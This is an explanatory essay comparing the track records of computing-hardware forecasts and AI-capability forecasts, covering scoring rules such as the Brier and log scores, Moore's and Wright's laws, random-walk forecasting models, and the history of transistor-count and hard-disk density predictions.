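# Why forecasts of computing hardware have done better than forecasts of AI abilities

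## Two kinds of forecast and how they are scored

Technology forecasting is the practice of predicting what machines will be able to do, what they will cost, and when. It is more than a century old, but it became a structured discipline only after the Second World War, when, according to the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the US government wanted to identify technologies of military importance. People often cite predictions about computing hardware (how many transistors fit on a chip, what a unit of storage costs) as successes, and predictions about artificial intelligence as failures. Whether that contrast is real depends a good deal on how one scores a forecast.

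In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a US research organisation, listed one hundred technical innovations that they expected by the end of the century. The list appeared in their book *The Year 2000* and in *Toward the Year 2000*, an issue of the journal *Daedalus*, where they wrote that innovation in these areas "will almost certainly occur". It includes pocket phones, home computers and satellite broadcasts direct to the home, as well as human hibernation, programmed dreams and artificial moons.

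Thirty-five years later, Albright (2002) checked the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*. According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016), eight experts independently rated each item from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?"), and an item counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% of the items passed. Cheap high-capacity communication and the pervasive use of computers in business were among the best-rated items, while hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

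Accuracy varied widely by field. According to the Bell Labs summary of his paper, Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including aerospace, materials, defence and health. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with about half or less in every other field. Albright's explanation is that the technologies behind computing and communication were already becoming more capable and less expensive in 1967, that this was visible at the time, and that the trends continued. Falling costs also made it cheaper to experiment, so more people could contribute and keep the trend going.

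A visible trend helped forecasters only if it continued, and in 1967 nobody could be sure which trends would. The economist John Kay, looking back at the same list, observed that anyone in 1966 who projected the historic pace of change in materials, transport and pharmacology would have expected far more progress than happened. Electronics was the only field where such a projection would have been too low.

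Muehlhauser is cautious about how much anyone can learn from the 45%. Many items are vague ("New techniques for keeping physically fit", for instance), and the judges disagreed most about those. The judges also differed greatly in how many items they passed overall. No one in 1967 asked other experts about the same hundred items, so it is hard to tell whether predicting "pervasive business use of computers" took unusual foresight or was common at the time. The figures for single fields are even less reliable, because the hundred items are split among nine fields.

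### Hardware forecasts and capability forecasts

Albright's result is also limited as evidence about AI because it compares computing with hibernation and missile defence, and most of the computing items concern equipment and its spread. One exception is item 76, which predicts the use of computers for translation, teaching and medical diagnosis and, "to some degree", as a "general intellectual collaborator". A judge in 2002 could have marked it correct because computers were by then routine in design and calculation, which the item also mentions, or wrong because no computer was much of a collaborator.

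A *hardware forecast* is a prediction of a physical or economic quantity of computing, such as transistors per chip, bits per square inch or operations per dollar. For example, Moore's law is the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip will double every two years, which amounts to a 32-fold increase over ten years. A *capability forecast* is a prediction that an AI system will do a stated task or reach a stated test score by a stated date. An example is "A computer will beat the world chess champion by 2000", which came true in 1997.

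Capability forecasts are harder to state precisely than hardware forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, collected old predictions that a reader can now mark right or wrong and others that no one can. The checkable ones all give quantities, such as a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000 or a data relay system running at gigabit rates. A 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is uncheckable, because it is unclear whether a chess program would count, or a machine that passed IQ tests and could do nothing else. Anyone comparing the records of hardware and capability forecasts must either leave out such vague forecasts or score them by interpretation.

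### Points, probabilities and scores

The simplest forecast is a point forecast, which gives a single number or date with no indication of confidence. Its score is how far it was from the truth. A probability forecast gives the chance of an outcome, such as "70% likely by 2030". A single outcome can hardly show that 70% was wrong, so scoring this kind of forecast requires a batch of them.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy should occur. On the most natural reading of their text, Kahn and Wiener were poorly calibrated. They wrote that they would probably agree with about 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considers a more charitable interpretation and rejects it, because the book has a second list of "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener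 described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That range runs up to odds of five to one, or 83%, so they must have considered the innovations on the main list more than 83% likely. Less than half of them came true. For comparison, Muehlhauser cites a review of experiments in which untrained people who said they were 90% sure of an answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question were right 70–80% of the time.

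Calibration alone is a weak test. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody which days to carry an umbrella. The usual remedy comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that depends both on calibration and on how well the forecaster separates the days that turn out wet from those that stay dry. In its modern form for yes/no questions, the Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *x*, where *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

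B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible result, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so its values are twice as large.) The log score is the main alternative. It is the logarithm of whatever probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, so higher is better and 0 is the maximum. Here are both scores for three invented questions:

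| Question | Stated probability | Happened? | Squared gap | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chip with a trillion transistors goes on sale by the due date | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| The price of storage halves by the due date | 60% | No | 0.36 | −0.92 |
| An AI system wins a named translation contest by the due date | 20% | No | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| Mean | | | 0.14 | −0.41 |

Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25 and −0.69, so this forecaster did better than that. The two scores diverge at extreme probabilities. Had the forecaster put 99% on the second question, the squared gap would have been 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, and the log score −4.6. At 100%, the log score would have been minus infinity, according to *Scores FAQ* by the forecasting platform Metaculus, and no number of later successes could offset it. Metaculus prefers log scores because they are sensitive to probabilities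 below 10% and above 90%, where many consequential events lie.

Both scores are *proper*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Brier wanted this because earlier systems encouraged "playing the system". If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* and announces *q*, the expected squared gap is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, compares these two scores with the plain, unsquared gap, which is not proper. The unsquared gap rewards exaggeration, because a forecaster who believes 70% can expect a gap of 0.42 by announcing 70% but only 0.30 by announcing 100%.

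On the Brier scale, a forecaster who put 90% on each of Kahn and Wiener's items and got 45% of them right would score 0.45, far worse than one who said 50% throughout. The same 90% applied to the computing and communication items alone, with 80% correct, would score 0.17. Muehlhauser's 2019 review warns that Brier scores from different subjects are not directly comparable, because some subjects are easier to forecast, so the better score does not by itself show more skill in computing. A score is easier to interpret beside that of a simple baseline forecast, as Brier's own example shows. His ten rain forecasts score 0.095 on the modern scale, while saying 30% every time (it rained on three of the ten occasions) would have scored 0.21. The equivalent baseline for a hardware forecast might be a straight continuation of last year's trend, which is already a demanding standard, but a capability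 forecast often has no obvious baseline.

Hardware forecasts are also usually about an amount, which a yes/no score does not fit. Forecasting tests now use a second measure for amounts. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page, for instance, reports how well AI systems forecast 1,907 questions whose answers are already known, using the Brier score for the 1,515 yes/no questions and the ranked probability score for the 392 numerical ones. The ranked probability score applies the same squared-gap idea across a range of possible values.

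### Errors of level and errors of date

Most old forecasts about computing didn't include probabilities, so a comparison has to use the size of their errors. Hardware forecasts typically get the amount wrong, while capability forecasts typically get the date wrong. For example, hardware might reach only half the predicted level by the due date, or a machine might do a task six years late. Because these errors are in different units, nobody can tell which is worse just by looking at them.

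For a quantity that grows at a steady percentage rate, one can convert the first kind of error into the second. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) write the general form of Moore's law as a straight line when the logarithm of cost is plotted against time, with some noise around it. On such a chart an error of level is the vertical distance between forecast and reality, an error of date is the horizontal distance, and the slope of the line links them:

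years late = doubling time × log₂(predicted level ÷ actual level)

If a quantity doubles every two years, reaching only half the predicted level means it is two years late, and reaching an eighth means it is six years late. If it doubles every six years, half the predicted level already means six years late. When a trend is slow, even a small error in level can be a large error in time. A 1972 forecast in Muehlhauser's 2019 collection put carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, an error of under 3%, but the concentration didn't reach 380 until about 2005. A forecast of transistor counts that was four times too high would have been off by a similar number of years.

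A forecast's error also depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose a forecaster assumes that a quantity doubles every two years, but it really doubles every two and a half. The forecast is too high by a factor of two after ten years and by a factor of four after twenty. The quantity reaches the ten-year forecast two and a half years late and the twenty-year forecast five years late, a delay of a quarter of the forecast's length in both cases. When some forecasts look five years ahead and others fifty, the delay divided by the forecast's length is therefore a fairer measure than either the factor or the delay alone.

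An error in years can rarely be converted into an error in level. A program either beats the champion or does not, so there is no level to compare unless someone was recording a rating or test score along the way. Years are therefore the natural common unit, though an imperfect one. The formula assumes that growth continues after the due date, and if it stops, the predicted level never arrives. If a capability has still not appeared, we can give only a minimum error in years. Albright's scale does not measure lateness, so on a strict reading an item that arrived in 2001 would be a "Not Yet", the same as human hibernation, which has still not arrived.

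### Extrapolation and judgement

The forecasts differ in method as well as in units. *Trend extrapolation* means fitting a rate of change to past data and continuing it. A *judgemental forecast* is a person's prediction based on knowledge and opinion, with no fixed formula. Judgemental methods include surveys of experts and the Delphi technique, in which a panel makes predictions, sees the combined results and revises its predictions, often several times.

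People were discussing both approaches when Kahn and Wiener were drawing up their list. In a meeting recorded in *Toward the Year 2000*, the oceanographer Roger Revelle predicted that by 2000 the air would hold about 25% more carbon dioxide than in 1900, which was close to what happened. He said this prediction rested entirely on statistics. He thought the extra gas might raise temperatures by a few tenths of a degree or by three or four degrees, depending on causal relationships that no one yet understood well. Forecasts of computing have a similar structure. One can project the amount of computing power from a chart, but what a machine will be able to do depends also on how that power translates into abilities, and for a long time people could only offer opinions about that.

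Both methods can fail. Daniel Bell, who chaired the meeting, said that he and his colleagues had come to distrust extrapolation for anything beyond "the barest kind of baseline". The standard objection, which LessWrong's *Technological forecasting* page repeats, is that steady exponential growth looks exactly like the early part of a curve that later flattens. The accuracy of judgement depends on the question. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which analysed forecasts looking 5 to 25 years ahead, specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

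Comparing the two records is difficult because method and subject tend to go together. People extrapolate hardware trends from long data series, but for decades they had almost no data on machine abilities and had to guess. The two records might therefore differ because the methods differed, and not because chips are inherently more predictable than AI. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) offers some support for this. It tested nine attributes of past forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods did best overall and were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. If that pattern holds for computing, experts on AI could have been broadly right about what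 was coming and still have a poor record on dates.

But Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest, and they could not tell why from their data. So the subject of a forecast may matter as well as the method, though one might expect forecasts about robots to do as poorly as those about AI. Hardware is usually forecast by fitting trends and AI abilities by asking experts, so separating the two influences requires exceptions, such as experts guessing at a hardware quantity or a fitted trend predicting a test score.

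## How a hardware trend is extrapolated

### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratory of the American chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to forecast the next ten years of his industry. In his article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore 1965), he simply extrapolated a trend from five data points. People later named this forecast Moore's law.

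The forecast concerned the number of components (transistors, resistors and so on) per circuit at which each component costs least to make. Chip makers build many circuits at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and processing a wafer costs about the same however many components it holds. Mollick (2006) explains how this leads to a U-shaped cost curve. Packing more components into a circuit makes each one cheaper, but it also raises the chance that a defect will ruin the whole circuit, and beyond some point the ruined circuits cost more than the packing saves. As manufacturing improves, the bottom of the U moves towards larger circuits. Moore put it at 50 components in 1965, and expected about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. The number had been doubling roughly every year, and he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. (The 1970 figure is a little cautious,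 since five doublings from 50 would give 1,600.)

Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalls a 1964 panel where other industry executives guessed at similar quantities. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments, looking about ten years ahead, expected the industry to make 750 million logic gates a year. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 gates on a single wafer, and Lester Hogan of Motorola predicted that a finished wafer would cost $10. Together, these forecasts imply that the whole industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year, costing $30,000 in total. At the time, Moore thought Haggerty the most perceptive of the three and Knowles ridiculous. Knowles turned out to be right, Hogan was close after allowing for inflation and larger wafers, and Haggerty was far too low. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that an expert's judgemental forecast of a hardware quantity can be badly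 wrong.

In 1975 the number of components on the most complex circuits was still doubling about every year. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore 1975), Moore split this growth into its causes. The number had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. That left a factor of about 100 for what he called "cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. He expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking, but designers had almost no wasted space left to remove, and he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years by the end of the decade, and that circuits would hold several million components within ten years.

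The two-year figure is less precise than it appears. Larger chips and finer lines accounted for about nine of the sixteen doublings since 1959, so they alone would have produced a doubling every 1.7 years. Moore later explained that he had rounded the contribution of cleverness up to half for simplicity.

As Mollick notes, the new slope was right but the predicted level was too high. Moore explained the mistake by saying that he "knew too much". He had delayed the slowdown in his forecast by five years because Intel was developing a dense new type of memory, the charge-coupled device, which he expected to keep the yearly doubling going. These memories were so sensitive to radiation that a single particle from the chip's own packaging could erase several bits. Intel gave up on them, and the slowdown came at once. Forecasting five more years of doubling every year, instead of every two years,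 would have made the predicted level nearly six times too high, or five years too early at the new rate.

Mollick argues that Moore's law looks like one accurate prediction largely because people kept revising it. Moore's 1965 forecast was about the circuits with the cheapest components, while his 1975 forecast was about the most complex circuits. By the early 1980s, people treated the law as a rule about DRAM, the chips that serve as a computer's main memory. In a popular later version, chip performance doubles every 18 months. Anyone assessing the law's accuracy therefore has to specify which version they mean.

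### Why the line is straight

A quantity that doubles every year soon rises so steeply on an ordinary chart that its early values are invisible. A logarithmic scale gives every doubling the same height, so steady doubling becomes a straight line. Each step on the scale of Moore's chart is one doubling. The chart starts with a single transistor in 1959 and reaches 65,536, or sixteen doublings, in 1975.

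In symbols, let p be the cost of one unit of a technology and y its natural logarithm. Steady exponential change then means

yₜ = y₀ + μt

where μ, the *drift*, is the slope of the line. A drift of −0.1 means that cost falls by about 10% a year. For larger values the percentage and the drift diverge: with a drift of −0.4, cost is multiplied by e^(−0.4) = 0.67 each year, a fall of a third. A quantity that doubles every two years has a drift of +0.35.

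Once a trend plots as a straight line, a forecaster needs only a ruler to extend it, even when there is no good reason to expect it to continue. In his 1975 speech, Moore said that wafers had grown about as fast as the chips on them and should go on growing. A colleague at Intel later pointed out that this implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000. When Moore told the story in 2006, the largest wafers in use were about 12 inches across.

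### From a line to a range of outcomes

A ruler gives only a point forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, built a model that adds a range of likely outcomes. It treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Each year, the log of a technology's cost changes by the drift μ plus a random shock nₜ. The shocks are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation K, so K measures how much the technology's progress varies from year to year.

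Modeling the price as a random walk differs from the usual practice of fitting a line through all the points by least squares. Suppose a factory fire raises the price of memory by 20%. A forecaster who trusts the fitted line expects the price to return to that line. In a random walk the shock is permanent, and the forecast starts again from the new price. Later shocks add to it, so forecast errors grow with time.

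To make a forecast, one takes the average yearly change over the past m years as the estimate of the drift. The changes in between cancel out, so this is just the latest log cost minus the log cost m years earlier, divided by m. The forecast for t years ahead is the latest value plus t times the estimated drift. The variance of its error is

K² × (t + t²/m)

The first term comes from t future shocks, each with variance K². The shocks are independent, so their variances add up to K²t. The second term comes from not knowing the true drift. An average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m, and a forecast t years ahead multiplies any error in the drift by t, so the variance becomes K²t²/m. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back, and the second is larger for longer forecasts.

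The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m changes. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond replace the normal distribution with the Student distribution, which assigns a higher probability to large errors. The adjustment doubles the expected squared error (measured in units of the estimated K) when m is 5, but adds only about 12% when m is 20.

Suppose the log of a technology's cost has a drift of −0.4 a year, K is 0.2, and a forecaster with 20 years of data looks 10 years ahead. The forecast change in log cost is −4, so cost should fall by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The variance of the error is 0.04 × (10 + 100/20) = 0.6, so the standard deviation is about 0.77. This is a factor of about 2.2 in cost, or about two years of progress at 0.4 a year. A forecaster who expects a 55-fold fall should therefore not be surprised by a 25-fold or a 120-fold one.

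The next table repeats this calculation, again with 20 years of data and a 10-year forecast, for some of the drifts and noise levels that Farmer and Lafond measured.

| Technology | Drift per year | K | One standard deviation as a factor in cost | The same in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 0.32 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| DRAM | −0.45 | 0.38 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
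| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Geothermal electricity | −0.05 | 0.02 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 1.4 | 15 |

Computer hardware is the hardest of these technologies to forecast when errors are measured in cost, but among the easiest when they are measured in years, because its trends are so steep. Farmer and Lafond found that noise rises with the speed of improvement, but a little less than in proportion, so faster technologies tend to have smaller errors in years. Forecasts of a slow technology can be just as accurate in years if its progress is steady enough, as with geothermal electricity. Still, some of the good reputation of hardware forecasts may come from the speed of the trend.

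The formula assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last. This is not quite true in most of the data, where one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another, partly because many series record yearly averages, and averaging a random walk makes neighbouring changes resemble each other. Farmer and Lafond therefore add a fraction θ of last year's shock to this year's change. The central forecast stays the same, but the range has to be wider because runs of good or bad luck can now move cost further from it. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple approximation for long forecasts from long records, which is to multiply the variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). With θ = 0.63, the value Farmer and Lafond preferred, this comes to 1.9. In the invented example their full formula gives 1.8, and one standard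 deviation grows from a factor of 2.2 to 2.8, or from about two years to 2.6.

### Testing the model on old data

A *hindcast* applies a forecasting method to old data and checks it against what followed. Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had improved at a statistically significant rate. For each one, they chose a past date, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast every later year in the record. They then moved the date forward a year and did the same again. This gave 8,212 possible forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less. They divided each error by the size the model predicted for that technology and horizon. If the model is right, the scaled errors for milk, magnesium and transistors should all follow the same Student distribution.

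With independent shocks, the model predicted squared forecast errors only about half as large as the real ones. When it allowed for autocorrelation, with θ = 0.63, it matched the growth of errors across nearly the whole range from 1 to 20 years. To check the shape of the error distribution, Farmer and Lafond generated thousands of artificial data sets from the model, and between 16% and 21% of them strayed from the Student distribution by more than the real data did. At long horizons progress was slightly slower than forecast, though the bias was not significant for forecasts of up to 11 years. Errors shrank as the number of past changes used to make the forecast rose from 4 to 16, as expected if each technology's drift stays fairly constant.

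This is good evidence that the method estimates the size of its own errors well, but the test was somewhat lenient. Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it matched the errors. Averaging their estimates for individual technologies gives only 0.25, which is inconsistent with the data. The match is still some evidence for the method, because a single number could easily have failed to fit twenty horizons at once. They also decided which technologies were improving by using the complete records, which a forecaster would not have. That excluded nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and crude oil, whose price showed no overall trend.

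Only four of the 53 technologies are electronic hardware: transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes. They account for about a sixth of the forecasts of up to 20 years, while American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for a fifth. Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight made no qualitative difference. In a short test on processors alone, described in the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and all the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell inside their predicted range. Outside computing, Baumgärtner and Farmer report in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) that the 2015 method has so far produced good forecasts of renewable energy costs, with actual costs typically falling within its 95% ranges.

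### Wright's law

In the model above, costs fall as time passes, whatever anyone does. Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, links cost to experience instead. Each time cumulative output (everything made so far) doubles, unit cost falls by a constant percentage. As an equation,

log cost = constant + ω × log(cumulative output)

Lafond and colleagues estimate ω at −0.38 for solar modules, so each doubling of cumulative output cuts cost by 23%. They estimate −0.85 for transistors, a cut of about 44% per doubling.

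Forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart. Lafond and colleagues ran hindcasts with both on 51 technologies, and in the vast majority of cases the errors had the same sign and a similar size. This is because output of these products has tended to grow exponentially. If cumulative output grows at a steady rate r, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with a drift of ω × r. For transistors r was 0.58 a year, which gives a drift of −0.49, close to the measured drift of −0.50. Changes in yearly output have little effect on the growth of cumulative output, because a single year adds little to the total. For aluminium, the growth rate of yearly output had a standard deviation of 0.26, compared with 0.04 for cumulative output.

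An earlier study, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues 2013), compared six proposed laws on 62 technologies and had a similar result. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that the researchers dropped it from the statistical comparison. In both studies, the hindcasts for Wright's law used the actual later output, which a real forecaster would also have to predict, so the law's slight advantage may not hold in practice.

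The two laws give different forecasts when the growth of output changes. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind power kept growing at current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth must slow before then. The median forecast for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour if cost depends on time alone, but $12–15 under Wright's law with plausible paths for deployment. Nobody yet knows which law is better in such conditions. The choice also matters for policy. If making more of something lowers its cost, governments and companies can speed up the trend by buying or investing more. This possibility is important for chips, because manufacturers spent heavily to stay on schedule.

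### When the drift changes

Over very long periods, information technology has improved faster than exponentially. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examined six measures of progress: data storage per unit of volume, bandwidth, calculations per second, and each of these per dollar. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century, with technologies such as punch cards and mechanical calculators. The paper used only record-setting machines and tested whether doubling times had stayed constant. In all six series, doubling times had become shorter, and the data were inconsistent with steady exponential growth. An exponential trend fitted to the early decades and extended to 2000 would have predicted too little progress.

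It is unclear which curve should replace the straight line. One that fits well reaches infinity at a definite date, which is physically impossible. Two straight lines with a break between them fit about as well, as does a curve whose growth rate grows exponentially. These curves are close together over the years with data but diverge widely afterward. The researchers warn that none of them may predict well, because they tested how the curves fit the past and did not run hindcasts. Farmer and Lafond think a straight line may be a reasonable approximation over 50 years or less.

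A bend in the line means that the drift has changed. The random-walk model cannot predict such a change, because it assumes that the drift is constant and that only the forecaster's estimate of it is uncertain. If the drift in the invented example drops from −0.4 to −0.2 just after the forecast, cost falls about 7-fold in ten years instead of 55-fold, and takes another ten years to reach the predicted level. The error at ten years is 2.6 times the original standard deviation, or 1.9 times the wider one that allows for autocorrelation. Ten years after the change, a forecaster who averages over the past 20 years would still estimate the drift at −0.3, because half of the data come from before the change.

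Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break and point to several clear cases in their data. Their hindcasts include these cases, so the ranges already reflect the breaks typical of the 53 technologies. The ranges don't show whether a particular technology's trend is about to break, and they don't allow for a break much larger than those in the sample.

To anticipate a change in a trend, a forecaster needs information beyond the trend line, as Moore had in 1975 when he saw that one of his three sources of growth was running out. Baumgärtner and Farmer make a similar argument about wind power. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen in almost three decades of data. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so the overall decline has to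 slow. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind electricity to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. A fixed cost can have a large effect even when it starts as a small part of the total. If a product costs $100 and $20 of that never changes, a 55-fold fall in the rest makes the product less than five times cheaper.

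## The record on chips, storage and prices

Some computing trends have held, while others have bent in this way. Transistor counts have followed Moore's two-year doubling for about half a century. Hard disks had an even better record until about 2010, but then fell so far behind their earlier trend that a well-known projection for 2020 was off by a factor of twenty.

### Transistors per chip

Moore's 1965 forecast was about right. In 1975 he slowed his predicted rate to a doubling every two years. Applied to that year's 65,000 components, this rate gives 137 billion by 2017. *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* (Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, 2017) describes flash memory chips of that year that held 256 billion bits on a square of silicon 12 millimetres wide. Flash, the kind of memory in phones and solid-state drives, stores bits in cells of one transistor each. These chips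 stored three bits per cell, so they had about 85 billion transistors. After 42 years, the extrapolation was 1.6 times the actual count, which put it 1.4 years ahead.

Processors have also stayed close to the predicted trend. Intel's first, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and doubling every two years gives 218 billion by 2024. Nvidia's Blackwell chip of that year had 208 billion. But Blackwell consists of two pieces of silicon joined in one package, and each piece has about half the predicted number, which would make it about two years late. Flash memory makers also needed a new method, and stacked cells in 40 or more layers because they could hardly shrink them any further.

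The cost of each transistor has followed the forecast slightly less closely than the transistor count has. If chips double in complexity every two years and cost the same to make, the cost per bit should fall by 29% a year, or 16-fold over the eight years to 2016. The price of flash memory fell about 10-fold in that time, which put it a year and a half behind.

Moore's law for main memory (DRAM) failed much earlier, around the turn of the century. Rieber and Muehlhauser's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* quotes a textbook account in which DRAM makers quadrupled the capacity of a chip every three years for two decades. From 1998 to 2006 they doubled it every two years, and from 2006 to 2010 they doubled it only once. Extending the old rate from 1998 would have given a 256-fold rise by 2010, but the actual rise was 32-fold. The three missing doublings would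 have taken another six years at the 1998–2006 rate, or twelve at the later one.

Some hardware forecasts also failed, including several prominent predictions that Moore's law was about to end. In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology calculated how small a working transistor could be, and concluded that a square centimetre of silicon might hold as many as 10 to 100 million. The flash chips of 2017 had about 59 billion per square centimetre, or roughly a billion in each layer. In 2002 the physicist Laszlo Kish warned that electrical noise could break the trend abruptly within six to eight years. Moore himself said in 2007 that he expected a fundamental barrier in ten to fifteen years. Transistor counts were still rising after all of these dates. The obstacles were real, but each calculation assumed a particular transistor design, which engineers later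 changed.

### Hard disks

For disks, the equivalent of the transistor count is areal density, the number of bits per square inch of the disk's surface. It rose about 1,000-fold in the fifteen years to 2005, much faster than Moore's law. That year Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, made several forecasts in *Kryder's Law*, a profile in Scientific American, including at least 200 gigabits per square inch within two years and 400 or 500 within four. Seagate had already built a prototype of the technology he was relying on. Fontana and colleagues, who worked at IBM, list 380 gigabits for 2008 and 530 for 2009, so his four-year forecast was right and his two-year forecast almost certainly was too.

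Kryder also expected density to reach a terabit (1,000 gigabits) in about six years. It was 750 gigabits in 2011 and reached a terabit three or four years late, in 2014 according to the Computer History Museum's *HDD Areal Density Reaches 1Tb/Square Inch* or in 2015 according to IBM's figures. His forecast of how people would use disks was less accurate. He thought small drives would spread into phones and cameras and that the average American would own 10 to 20 of them within a few years, but those devices came to use flash memory instead.

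The best-known forecast came four years later, in Kryder and Kim's *After Hard Drives* (2009), which compared disks with 13 technologies that might replace them by 2020. Kryder and Kim assumed that disk density would keep growing by about 40% a year. On that assumption, a 2.5-inch drive with two platters (the spinning discs that hold the data) would store 40 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40. A news report, *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), gives the capacity as "more than 14 TB". Growth of 40% a year from the roughly 0.6 terabytes that such a drive held in 2009 would give 24 terabytes by 2020.

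Two-platter drives of this size held about 2 terabytes in 2020, a twentieth of the 40-terabyte forecast and a seventh of the 14-terabyte one. Platter capacity had doubled from about 0.3 to 0.6 terabytes between 2009 and 2014, or 15% growth a year. At that rate the 40-terabyte drive would be about 21 years late and the 14-terabyte drive 14 years late. The shortfall was obvious well before 2020. The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* pointed out in 2014 that typical platters held 500 gigabytes and would need to hold 20 terabytes by 2020, a 40-fold rise that would have required growth of about 85% a year. Even the largest drives of 2024, with ten bigger platters, held only about 30 terabytes.

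The price forecast also failed. Forty terabytes for $40 would have been $1 per terabyte, compared with about $200 in 2009. In IBM's figures, the average price fell by 19% a year, from $170 per terabyte in 2009 to $39 in 2016. At that pace it would reach $1 in about 2033. Kryder and Kim were right, however, on their original question of whether anything would be cheaper than disks. Flash cost 13 times as much per gigabyte as disk storage in 2009 and still cost 8 times as much in 2016.

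One reason for the slowdown was that as engineers packed bits more tightly, the magnetic grains became so small that ordinary heat could flip them. More stable materials exist, but a drive can write on them only while a laser heats the surface. The engineer David Rosenthal recalled in *Dr. Pangloss and the Road-Maps* (2013), on DSHR's Blog, that a 2008 Seagate roadmap had shown this method, heat-assisted recording, taking over from about 2009. By mid-2013 no company had shipped such a drive. Seagate then expected to start in 2014 and Western Digital in 2016, but large-scale shipments began only in 2024.

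Disk prices stayed at about $100 per terabyte from 2010 to 2012. Floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories in October 2011, but they were only part of the cause, because the fall in prices had already slowed in 2010, as Rosenthal noted in a later post on DSHR's Blog. By 2016 only three disk makers remained, and they were losing customers to flash. Yearly sales fell from 652 million drives in 2010 to 425 million in 2016. Rosenthal argued that falling sales raised the cost of each drive and left less money for research, which slowed progress further and made flash more attractive.

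Forecasters lowered their expectations, but not by enough. In 2012 the research firm IHS forecast that density would grow by 19% a year and reach as much as 1,800 gigabits per square inch in 2016, according to Advanced Television's *Hard drive densities doubling by 2016*. Its figure for 2013, 900 gigabits, was correct. But density then grew by only 7% a year and reached 1,100 in 2016. The forecast was 1.6 times the actual figure, and at 7% a year density would have taken another seven years to reach it. In 2013, Seagate and Western Digital also forecast growth of about 20% a year. Rosenthal had been predicting a marked slowdown since before the floods, so a forecast that a trend will break is sometimes right.

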